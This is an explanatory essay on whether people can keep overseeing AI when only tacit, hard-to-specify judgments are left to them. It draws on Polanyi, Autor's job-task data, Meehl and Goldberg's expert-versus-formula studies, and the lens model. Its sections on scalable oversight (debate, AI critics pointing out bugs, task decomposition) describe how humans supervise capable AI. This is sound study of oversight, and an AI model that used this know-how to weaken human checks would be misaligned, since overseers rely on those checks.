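# Whether human oversight of AI survives when only unmeasurable judgments are left to people

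## What people can judge but cannot specify

Human oversight of AI means having people check, correct or approve what AI systems produce. Examples include a radiologist reviewing a program's reading of a scan, an engineer approving AI-written code, and a paid rater choosing the better of two chatbot answers. As AI does more of the work, checking becomes a larger part of what remains for people. Much of that checking depends on judgments that nobody knows how to write down.

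An editor who reads two drafts of the same article can say within minutes that the second is better, and most experienced colleagues would agree. If a programmer asks for the rule behind the choice, the editor can give only partial reasons, such as a quicker opening, an argument in the right order, or a joke that should go. A program that applied those reasons would pass many bad drafts and reject some good ones. This is an unmeasurable judgment, a verdict that people can give on a piece of work although no written rule or automatic test for it exists yet. Whether people can keep overseeing AI with such judgments depends largely on why the rule is missing.

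### Tacit knowledge and Polanyi's paradox

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise without being able to state the rules. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and some hold a mistaken theory of it and cycle just as well. Another example was recognising a face. Any description of an acquaintance would fit millions of strangers, yet people recognise the acquaintance at a glance. The British police of the time had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness served only as one clue among others.

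Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. People attend to a whole, such as a face or a sentence, by relying on its parts. They cannot rely on a part in this way while attending to it. A batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and a word repeated twenty times with attention to its sound loses its meaning. Experts therefore learn much of their trade by practice under a teacher. A medical student can memorise the symptoms in a textbook, but in Polanyi's view the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

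People might still discover the rules behind these judgments. Polanyi allowed that studies of movement might one day reveal how cyclists balance. He claimed only that people could cycle before anyone had found out. He also thought such studies would always be incomplete, and that applying any explicit statement to experience takes tacit understanding. If the editor wrote a checklist that mentioned slow openings, whoever used it would still have to recognise one.

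The economist David Autor coined the phrase "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014, while explaining which jobs computers had taken over and which they had not. A programmer has to state the steps of a task, so tasks whose steps nobody can state were hard to program. An essay from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, argues that this is not a paradox but a constraint on how easily machines can take over a task, and that Autor himself treats it as a constraint. Engineers have two ways around it. They can simplify the surroundings, as Amazon did with warehouse robots that carried whole shelving units across a level floor while people still picked out the items. Or they can use machine learning, in which a program infers its own rules from many examples, such as the verdicts of an editor who cannot state the rule behind them.

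It is unclear how far that second route leads. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the labour economist Piore calls it a puzzle whether people could ever codify tacit knowledge, and asks whether anyone could understand it scientifically even if they did.

### Three kinds of task

People can specify some tasks well enough to write programs for them. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Karpathy calls these hand-written programs Software 1.0. He says that anyone forecasting in the 1980s which jobs computers would change should have asked whether the work followed an easily specified algorithm, as typing and bookkeeping did.

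A machine can check the results of other tasks automatically, whether or not anyone can say how to do them. In machine learning, a developer sets an objective and a training procedure searches for a neural network that scores well on it. According to Karpathy, a task suits this approach to the extent that an AI can practise it. The AI must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward each one. Mathematics and code fit well, since software can check a formal proof or run a program against tests. Progress on such tasks has been fast, and AI has surpassed top human experts on some of them.

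That leaves tasks people can only judge, such as the editor's choice of draft. Karpathy's examples are creative work, strategy, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense. Here AI has to rely on imitation or on skill that happens to carry over from other training, and Karpathy describes such tasks as lagging.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar distinction in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may differ about the answer. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although it is hard to specify what makes the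 answer correct. On other fuzzy tasks, which they call hard-to-supervise, human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how far a set of laboratory tests predicts an AI system's behaviour in the world.

No programmer ever wrote down a satisfactory rule for recognising a bus, but computers learned to do it from pictures that people had labelled. Developers now apply much the same method to prose and conversation, using reward models, which learn from human verdicts to score outputs. So machines can still take over a task that people can judge but cannot specify.

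### Three reasons a judgment may be unmeasurable

Things that resist measurement differ in their prospects for a human role, but writers on automation tend to put them all in one category. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that whether AI can take over a task used to depend on whether the task was routine, and now depends on whether it can be measured. They count as non-measurable the tacit experience of senior professionals, long-horizon research, and goods whose value lies in status and human consensus. These have little in common except that they resist measurement.

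Judgment that comes from professional experience may be unmeasurable because nobody has codified it yet. An editor's sense that an opening is dull, for example, could follow regularities that no one has worked out. Catalini and colleagues suggest that much of human intuition may be the processing of data "we have not yet learned to compress". They say this compression happens as senior professionals turn what they know into training data and so help to build their own replacements, which they call the Codifier's Curse. If a judgment is unmeasurable for this reason, the human role should last roughly until somebody has collected enough examples of that judgment to train an AI.

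The need for human judgment could last longer where the underlying knowledge keeps changing. Piore compares tacit knowledge to a language, which its speakers change so steadily that any written grammar goes out of date. On factory floors he watched operators take over new machines from the engineers who had designed them. The operators came to understand the machines in their own way, had great trouble putting that understanding into words, and often altered the equipment. A model trained on last year's operators' judgments would need this year's too. Supplying them would keep some people employed, though perhaps not many.

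Other judgments have a right answer, but it arrives too late to help. If an editor says that a novel will still find readers in thirty years, nobody can check that prediction until then. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example from the history of physics. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the error because they could test their hypotheses. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have corrected their errors less effectively. Alignment researchers are in a worse position than either group, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, and mistakenly judging a system safe could itself lead to catastrophe.

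AI is hard to train on tasks whose outcomes are slow to appear, because there is little data to learn from. Daron Acemoglu, an economist whom Catalini and colleagues cite, estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that depend heavily on context and lack objective measures of success. But the people who do these tasks have had no better feedback to learn from. They may keep making such judgments for a long time only because there is not yet any evidence that they judge badly.

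Other verdicts depend only on what people want. Suppose the editor's two drafts are equally well made, but one is funny and the other solemn. Which one the magazine should run depends on what its owners and readers want the magazine to be. A court faces a similar choice when it weighs mercy against deterrence in sentencing. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use "judgment" for something close to this. In their account, people exercise judgment when nobody can describe or code the objective function, the formula that rates how good each outcome is.

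An AI system may predict very well what readers would say about the two drafts, but if the readers then change their minds, the prediction is wrong, not the readers. A human role of this kind could survive any improvement in AI, though it might not involve much work. Agrawal and colleagues show that better machine prediction makes some types of human judgment more valuable and others less. They also show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

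Most real verdicts combine several kinds of judgment. An editor choosing a draft draws on craft, guesses at what will last, and takes a view of what the magazine is for. This makes evidence about AI judges hard to interpret. A model that makes the same choices as good editors may have learned their craft, or it may have learned a fashion that the next generation will find embarrassing, and we can't tell which from its agreement with today's editors.

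### What a human overseer has to contribute

People might go on judging even after AI has become better at it, a possibility economists explain by distinguishing absolute from comparative advantage. One party has an absolute advantage over another in a task if it does the task better or with fewer resources. An AI model that marks essays more accurately and more cheaply than a teacher has an absolute advantage in marking. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other valuable output by doing it. The teacher can therefore keep a comparative advantage in marking if doing it would take the AI away from more valuable work than it would the teacher.

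This argument for human checkers is about how best to use scarce resources. It does not show that the human verdicts are right, which is the assurance safety researchers want. These researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods, usually involving help from AI, that are meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not reliably judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the difficulty as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

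The help can take several forms. In an example from the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a language model writes an entire code base. A human reviewer would probably miss many of the subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, the reviewer can much more easily tell whether it is a bug. In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Other proposals break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a safety assessment, because somebody still has to combine the answers, and the answers may share a hidden mistake.

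All these methods assume that a person with suitable help can still add correct information to the verdict. If the person adds none, the verdict would be just as accurate without them.

In experiments that Anthropic reported in 2022, people who talked with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. Longer conversations may be a sign of harder questions, but the pattern fits a simple strategy in which participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. People following this strategy would have contributed facts that the model lacked, without showing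 any ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Recchia and colleagues note that this contribution shrinks as models improve.

### Durable task or next task

One of two ways to read the record so far is that judgment will remain a human task. As machines take over the work, people move to deciding what is worth doing and whether the machines did it properly. Piore reads Autor as holding that only people can generate tacit knowledge, so machines will never completely replace that ability. Catalini and colleagues expect people to keep a comparative advantage in verifying AI's work and answering for it, settling conflicts of value, and acting without a reliable map of the situation.

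On the rival reading, judgment is the next task machines will learn. The IEET essay made this case against Autor in the mid-2010s. Autor had pointed out that IBM's Watson, the computer that beat champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and that Google's self-driving car depended on detailed maps prepared in advance. The essay replied that the failings of current machines are a poor guide to those of later ones, and that machines can replace people without working as people do. The essay has held up much better than Autor's examples on the pace of machine learning. Piore judged Autor more mildly, calling his conclusions premature but not necessarily wrong.

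Catalini and colleagues list the roles they expect people to keep, but add that AI agents increasingly absorb the judgment that economic models reserve for humans, and that the unmapped territory is shrinking. Their doubts are most convincing for judgments that nobody has codified yet, and least convincing where the standard is what people themselves want. Where outcomes take years to appear, machines may learn to reproduce human judgments long before anyone finds out whether those judgments were correct.

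## What four decades of job data show

Economists have long tracked which tasks employers stop paying people to do by combining official job descriptions with data on how many people hold each job and what they earn. The US data go back to 1960. For most of the period since then, computers did only what programmers had spelled out, so the data are better evidence about the loss of rule-based work than about the loss of judgment. Even so, machines had already taken over a good deal of checking before modern AI arrived.

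### Routine and nonroutine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. Nonroutine tasks were those whose rules nobody understood well enough to program, such as driving through city traffic or reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Autor later named this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox.

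Autor and colleagues measured the change using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which examiners from the US Department of Labor had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They picked five scales to represent five kinds of task. They scored each job by its rank in 1960, so that the average worker started at 50 on every scale, and then tracked how the average changed as people moved between occupations.

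| Kind of task | Scale that stood for it | Change in average score, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Nonroutine analytic | Quantitative reasoning | +6.8 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Nonroutine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Fell |

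Both kinds of routine work were growing in the 1960s, before computers spread. The later shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest and occurred among workers at every level of education. Autor and colleagues estimate that their model could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960 later used more computers, although this reliance accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

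The job data are good evidence that computers changed what employers wanted from people, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because none of the five scales measured whether anyone could state the rules of a task. In practice, a job counted as nonroutine if it called for mathematics, management or physical coordination. Checking included both routine and nonroutine work. Comparing a part with a written tolerance would presumably count as routine, but Autor and colleagues expected computers to increase demand for people who respond to discrepancies.

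### Growth at both ends of the pay scale

If computers take over rule-based work, people should end up in jobs whose rules nobody knows, and not all of those jobs pay well. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) describes two groups of such jobs. Managers, professionals and technicians do abstract tasks, which need problem-solving, intuition and persuasion. Cleaners, cooks, guards and care workers do manual tasks, which need people to adapt to their surroundings and deal with others in person. Employment grew in both groups, while the middle-wage jobs in sales, office work, production and machine operation fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Middle-wage jobs also fell as a share of employment between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries for which Autor gives figures.

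The lowest-paid jobs suggest that human judgment may not stay valuable just because machines lack it. Cleaners kept their work because no robot could do it, but their pay stayed low, partly because so many other people could. Judgments that no machine can make but almost any adult can would probably also stay with people and be poorly paid.

Job growth in the best-paid occupations slowed after 2000, and the top fifth of occupations by pay did not increase their share of employment between 1999 and 2007. Autor doubted that computers had begun to replace professionals too, because companies would then have been buying more computers, and investment in computers and software fell sharply after 2000 as a share of the economy. He suspected that the end of the dot-com boom had reduced the demand for skilled workers.

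### Two ways round the missing rules

Firms can automate a task without knowing its rules by simplifying the surroundings, as Amazon did in its warehouses. Autor notes that car factories use robots to fit windscreens, but firms that replace broken ones send a technician because every replacement is a little different.

Checking can disappear in the same way. Autor and colleagues observed in 2003 that cash machines had taken over much of the bank teller's work although they could not verify a signature. Banks had customers type in a number instead, so no machine had to learn to spot a forged signature. Comparing human and machine accuracy would not reveal a change like this, in which an organisation redesigns the work so that nobody has to make the judgment.

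The other way around the problem is machine learning. In 2014 Autor found its results sometimes uncannily accurate and sometimes baffling, and he reported that computer scientists disagreed about its future. Some expected machines to match or surpass people as data and computing power grew. Others suspected that machines would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. Autor gave the doubters' case some weight, pointing out that a chair is made for sitting on and that a program that has only seen pictures may struggle to work out what an object is for.

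The optimists were closer to the truth about the technology. Autor's examples of tasks that people understand only tacitly included writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do routinely. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online freelance markets.

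Autor was more accurate about employment. He thought commentators exaggerated how far machines would replace people, and in September 2025 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that the AI tools of the 2010s had not caused widespread job losses. Their evidence on newer systems is mixed. US firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff, but effects in Denmark were smaller than 1%. Job data can't show whether the doubters were right about exceptions. That question matters a great deal for oversight because human checkers are there to catch rare, serious errors.

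### Accounting clerks and stock clerks

Job counts don't show how the tasks within a job change. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared the tasks listed for 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning, because the two lists rarely use the same words. The model converted each description into coordinates, with similar descriptions close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if no 2018 task was close to it, and a 2018 task as added if no 1977 task was close to it.

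They then used the vocabulary of each task's description to estimate how much expertise the task requires. Specialists coin words for things they often need to discuss, so a description full of rare words confined to one subject probably describes specialist work. For example, "luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, measured in standard deviations from the average job.

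File clerks show how the arithmetic works. They scored 0.22 in 1977. About 13% of their tasks later disappeared, including operating a keypunch machine, and the lost tasks had an average score of −1.55. To find the effect, Autor and Thompson multiply the share of tasks removed by the gap between the two averages:

0.1316 × (0.22 − (−1.55)) = +0.23

The clerks had lost some of their easier tasks, so the work that remained was more expert on average.

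The measure predicts pay fairly well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the scale paid roughly a third more. But it works poorly for managers, because their tasks are described in vague phrases such as "improve efficiency" and so score as inexpert. This is a serious weakness for studying tacit knowledge, because the measure relies on people having special words for what they know, and they can't put tacit knowledge into words.

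Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on workers depends on which part of the job it removes. If machines take the easier tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take the harder tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

The main example compares two groups of clerks whose work computers transformed. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept tasks that required problem-solving and specialist knowledge. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real pay rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell by 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43.

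The same pattern holds on average across the 303 occupations, though other factors also affected these jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them, and call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### Checking among the automated tasks

Some of the tasks that computers took over from these clerks were checks. Accounting clerks had reconciled bank statements and identified discrepancies. Stock clerks had inspected goods against specifications and flagged items priced below the government support price. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner was right about checks of this kind when he warned in 1965, in a passage that Autor quotes, that machines threatened the office worker's "checking, calculating, remembering, comparing, okaying skills".

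Accounting clerks and stockroom workers were left with very different work. When software finds a mismatch in the accounts, somebody still has to work out what caused it and what to do about it, and that became more of the clerk's job. In the stockroom, computers took over much of the checking and people went on handling the goods. So checking is not always the last task left to people. In these jobs, computers took over checking where somebody had already written down the standard, but people still dealt with problems that needed an explanation nobody could program.

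Checking doesn't always count as expert work either. Proofreaders, whose job is almost entirely checking, ranked at only the 25th percentile of all occupations on Autor and Thompson's expertise scale.

Across all occupations, 66% of the removed tasks were routine, and 77% of the added ones were abstract. These percentages count every task equally, regardless of the occupation's size, so they overstate the support for the view that people move into judgment work as machines take over routine tasks. When Autor and Thompson weighted the tasks by employment, 46% of the removed tasks were routine and 44% were abstract. Abstract tasks still made up 72% of the additions, so work did shift towards them overall. Many abstract tasks also disappeared, though a task can drop out of a job description for reasons other than automation.

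Autor and Thompson used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to sort the tasks into routine, manual and abstract. They reviewed 100 of its answers by hand and agreed with 89. Deciding whether a task is abstract takes the sort of common sense that Autor described in 2014 as among the hardest things to automate.

### Decisions and unwritten practice

The share of US jobs that required decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018, according to Deming's figures as reported by Axios in *Automation puts a premium on decision-making jobs* (2021). Nearly half of the increase came after 2007. *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (Deming, 2021) argues that once machines do the routine work, the remaining tasks require open-ended choices. Experience also became more valuable. Workers' earnings typically peaked in their late thirties in 1960, but in their mid-fifties by 2017.

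Deming explains the change in earnings with a model of how people learn to decide. Workers predict the results of different actions under uncertainty, and their errors shrink as they see how similar decisions turned out. This learning takes longer in jobs where conditions vary a lot, so the rewards come later in a career. The model plausibly explains why older decision-makers earn more, but it also closely resembles machine learning. If Deming is right, part of experienced workers' advantage comes from having seen cases that no machine has data on, and that advantage would shrink as firms recorded more of their decisions.

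Customer support shows how this can happen. In *Generative AI at Work*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant, which suggested replies during customer chats. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, and the best agents gained little. The economists took this as a sign that the assistant had picked up the best agents' habits, without anyone having to write them down, and was passing them on to everyone else.

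The case is less troubling for human overseers than it may sound, because the company could measure the results of the agents' skill even though the skill itself was tacit. It could count how many problems each agent resolved, so it knew whose habits were worth copying. An editor's choice between two drafts produces no such count. It's also unclear how much workers learn from such help. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that when inexperienced people do better with AI on simple tasks, some may just be pasting in its output. More than 70% of the experiments in their review used simple, well-defined tasks, which leaves more ambiguous professional judgments largely unexamined.

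### Forecasts of which jobs AI will change

Economists also try to forecast which jobs AI will change by estimating each job's exposure, meaning how much of it AI could do or speed up. In a widely used method, a language model classifies each task, based on a description, by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that such measures capture only whether automation is feasible. Costs, laws and social attitudes then determine whether it happens and how fast.

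If tacit knowledge protects a task from automation, tasks that need a lot of it should be automated later than others. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, used AI models to score 19,000 US job tasks on four features meant to determine how easily AI could ever do them. The features are how much tacit knowledge a task requires, how much people differ in their ability at it, how much training data exists, and how far evolution has adapted the human brain to it in ways that neural networks lack. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least.

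Scores for tacit knowledge rose with wages. Schaal links this to evidence that AI has so far harmed the prospects of junior workers more than those of senior ones. This fits the idea that tacit knowledge delays automation, but the index can't test that idea because the scores already assume it. A proper test would score tasks in advance and then record when machines took over each one. The same kind of test could show whether machines take over tasks later when the results are hard to check, as Karpathy's account of verifiable tasks implies.

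The scores may also be too unstable to support such a test. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had AI models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Changing one setting, the randomness of the models' answers, altered more than 20% of the ratings. When the models also received news reports and research abstracts about what AI could do, the figure fell below 1.6%.

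Without that evidence, the ratings implied far more exposure in many industries than people's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggests. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that AI models exaggerate how much time AI would save. But slow adoption could produce a similar gap, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from records of use.

### The limits of job data

Job data show which tasks employers still paid people to do, but not whether people did them better than a machine would have. Accounting clerks earned more in 2018 because people who could do the remaining work were scarce. Their pay could have risen just as much if they were making as many mistakes as the clerks of 1980. An employer may keep a person on a task because the law requires it, customers expect it, or replacing an old system costs too much. When a human check disappears, the machine wasn't necessarily better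 at it, because the employer may have decided to do without the check.

The fact that machines do not yet do a task does not mean they cannot. Autor and colleagues allowed for this in 2003, writing that tasks demanding flexibility and creativity "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and mentioning in a footnote that researchers were developing neural networks. The term "nonroutine" described the limits of what programmers could manage at the time, though it sounds like a permanent feature of a task. Phones now read handwritten cheques from a photograph, and driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic.

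## Experts compared with models of their judgment

Since the 1920s, researchers have compared experts with formulas directly, which job data can't do, by giving both the same cases and checking whose predictions came true. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly every comparison, although many formulas were crude and some only counted points for and against. Later researchers found that a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments, with no information about the right answers, usually beat that expert.

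### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the evidence and reaches a view, while in statistical prediction, someone applies a formula or table to the evidence. Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate, according to a passage Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

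One of these studies followed 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted each student's grades from high school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw both numbers along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and notes from an earlier interview, and then interviewed the student. The study measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and grades, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if the predictions are no guide to the grades. For men, the counsellors scored 0.35 and the clerk 0.45. For women, the counsellors scored 0.69 and the clerk 0.70.

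The sociologist Burgess predicted whether prisoners in Illinois would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 facts about each prisoner favoured success. His predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, against 51% and 30% for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were slightly more accurate than his, but they had left out cases they found doubtful.

Meehl generalised cautiously because almost all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled some of the clinicians were. Later research covered a wider range of outcomes. Grove, Zald and colleagues reported in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour.

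*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), an earlier summary of the same project, counted 136 studies. Formulas did clearly better in 64, experts did clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. Experts usually had more information than the formula, and their years of experience made little difference to how they compared with it. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they did not reveal a kind of prediction at which people excel.

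Given the 64 close results, an employer will probably choose a clerk with a formula over an expert, since their accuracy is about the same. An overseer might gain by combining the expert and the formula, because the two may make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate.

### A formula fitted to the expert

Researchers need a record of outcomes to fit a formula that predicts them, and an editor choosing between drafts has none. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether anything could improve an expert's predictions when no such record exists.

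Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists looked at each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then modeled each psychologist with linear regression, which gives each score a weight so that the weighted scores add up to a number as close as possible to the psychologist's own rating. He used the patients' diagnoses only afterwards, as the correct answers against which he compared both the psychologists and their models.

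The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the average model's. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was more accurate 72% of the time.

He attributed this to human inconsistency. Tired, bored or distracted psychologists may rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors can only reduce their accuracy. A model applies the psychologist's usual policy every time. Meehl had originally chosen the task because clinicians believed that reading these profiles meant recognising complicated patterns among the scores. The psychologists never had to explain how they recognised such patterns, because their ratings were enough to build a model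 that was slightly more accurate than they were.

Averaging many people's ratings also removes most of their random error. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, slightly above the 0.33 for a model of this average. But this required 29 psychologists to read every profile, and a simple formula designed for the task had a correlation of 0.44.

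Goldberg recommended his method for cases without outcomes. He could test it only where outcomes existed, but he thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), which pooled 35 studies comparing people with models of their judgment, gives some reason for caution. The models improved on people more when the correct answer was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy, than when it was a test score or another person's opinion, which is often the only standard for unmeasurable judgments.

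### The lens model

An equation shows when an expert will beat a model of the expert. It is part of the lens model, which psychologists developed from Egon Brunswik's work. In the lens model, people see an outcome only indirectly, through cues such as test scores.

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
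- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own verdicts. Researchers usually call it consistency, although a judge who uses the cues in some complicated but regular way will also have a low Rs.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the importance they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is high if the judge departs from his or her usual policy in the cases where the outcome also departs from the best formula, and in the same direction.

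The equation comes from splitting both the verdicts and the outcomes into a part that a weighted sum of the cues predicts and a remainder that it doesn't. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so a judge's accuracy can come only from agreement between the predictable parts, which gives the first term, and agreement between the remainders, which gives the second. The square roots give the sizes of the remainders.

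A model of the judge keeps only the predictable part of the judge's judgments. It is perfectly consistent, so Rs is 1, the second term is zero, and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

Suppose an editor forecasts how well novels will sell. The editor weighs a book's recorded features sensibly (G = 0.9), and those features predict sales well (Re = 0.8), but the editor doesn't apply the policy very consistently (Rs = 0.7). If C = 0, the editor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A model of the editor has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

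To match the model, the editor needs about 0.22 from the second term. The square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, which multiply to 0.43, so C must be about 0.50. When the editor likes a book more than their usual policy would suggest, that extra enthusiasm must correlate at about 0.5 with how far the book outsells the formula's forecast. C measures valid knowledge that the model misses, which an unmeasurable judgment must contribute to be worth keeping.

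Setting the two accuracies equal gives the break-even value for any judge:

C = G · Re/√(1−Re²) · √((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

An expert needs a lower C to match the model of their judgment when the recorded cues predict the outcome poorly or when the expert is consistent. Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46 and Rs = 0.77, which put the break-even C at about 0.13. His psychologists had an average C of 0.08. They knew something that the models left out, but it raised their accuracy slightly less than their inconsistency lowered it.

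*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 tasks from 78 papers. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55, their models' accuracy was 0.64, and C was 0.05. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's averages into the break-even formula gives a break-even C of roughly 0.23 for experts and 0.39 for novices. Experts therefore came much closer than novices to justifying their departures from routine, but still fell short on average.

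C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.03 when an experimenter gave them the values. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the first group were using information missing from the researchers' models.

How long an expert's advantage is likely to last depends partly on where C comes from. Part of C can come from recognising patterns in the recorded cues that no weighted sum can express. Modern machine learning can find such patterns, so this part may disappear when a neural network replaces the regression. The rest comes from facts that nobody has recorded, such as a patient's manner at the bedside. A better model of the same records won't supply those facts, though better records might.

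Nobody can calculate C without knowing the outcomes. Editors who follow hunches depart from their usual policies whether the hunches are valuable or worthless, and nobody can tell which they are from the verdicts alone. Asking a second editor helps only a little, because editors who trained together may share a mistaken hunch.

### Choosing the cues

Goldberg's models might have succeeded because they captured the way experts weigh evidence. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1974 test of this explanation. For each of five studies, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, compared the judges and their models with 10,000 formulas that weighted the cues at random. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

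| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
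| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The figures are average correlations with the correct answer. Models with random weights did about as well as models with the experts' own weights, and models with equal weights did better than both. A model can therefore be more accurate than an expert without capturing anything subtle about how the expert weighs evidence. This weakens the claim that these models contained tacit knowledge, but the experts were still less accurate than formulas that contained even less of it.

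Dawes concluded that experts are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored separate features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' feature scores did predict survival, so the scores contained useful information that was missing from the overall ratings.

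In 1979 this left people with an important job, because no formula could read a slide or a letter of recommendation. AI models can now read both, so people are no longer the only ones who can do that job.

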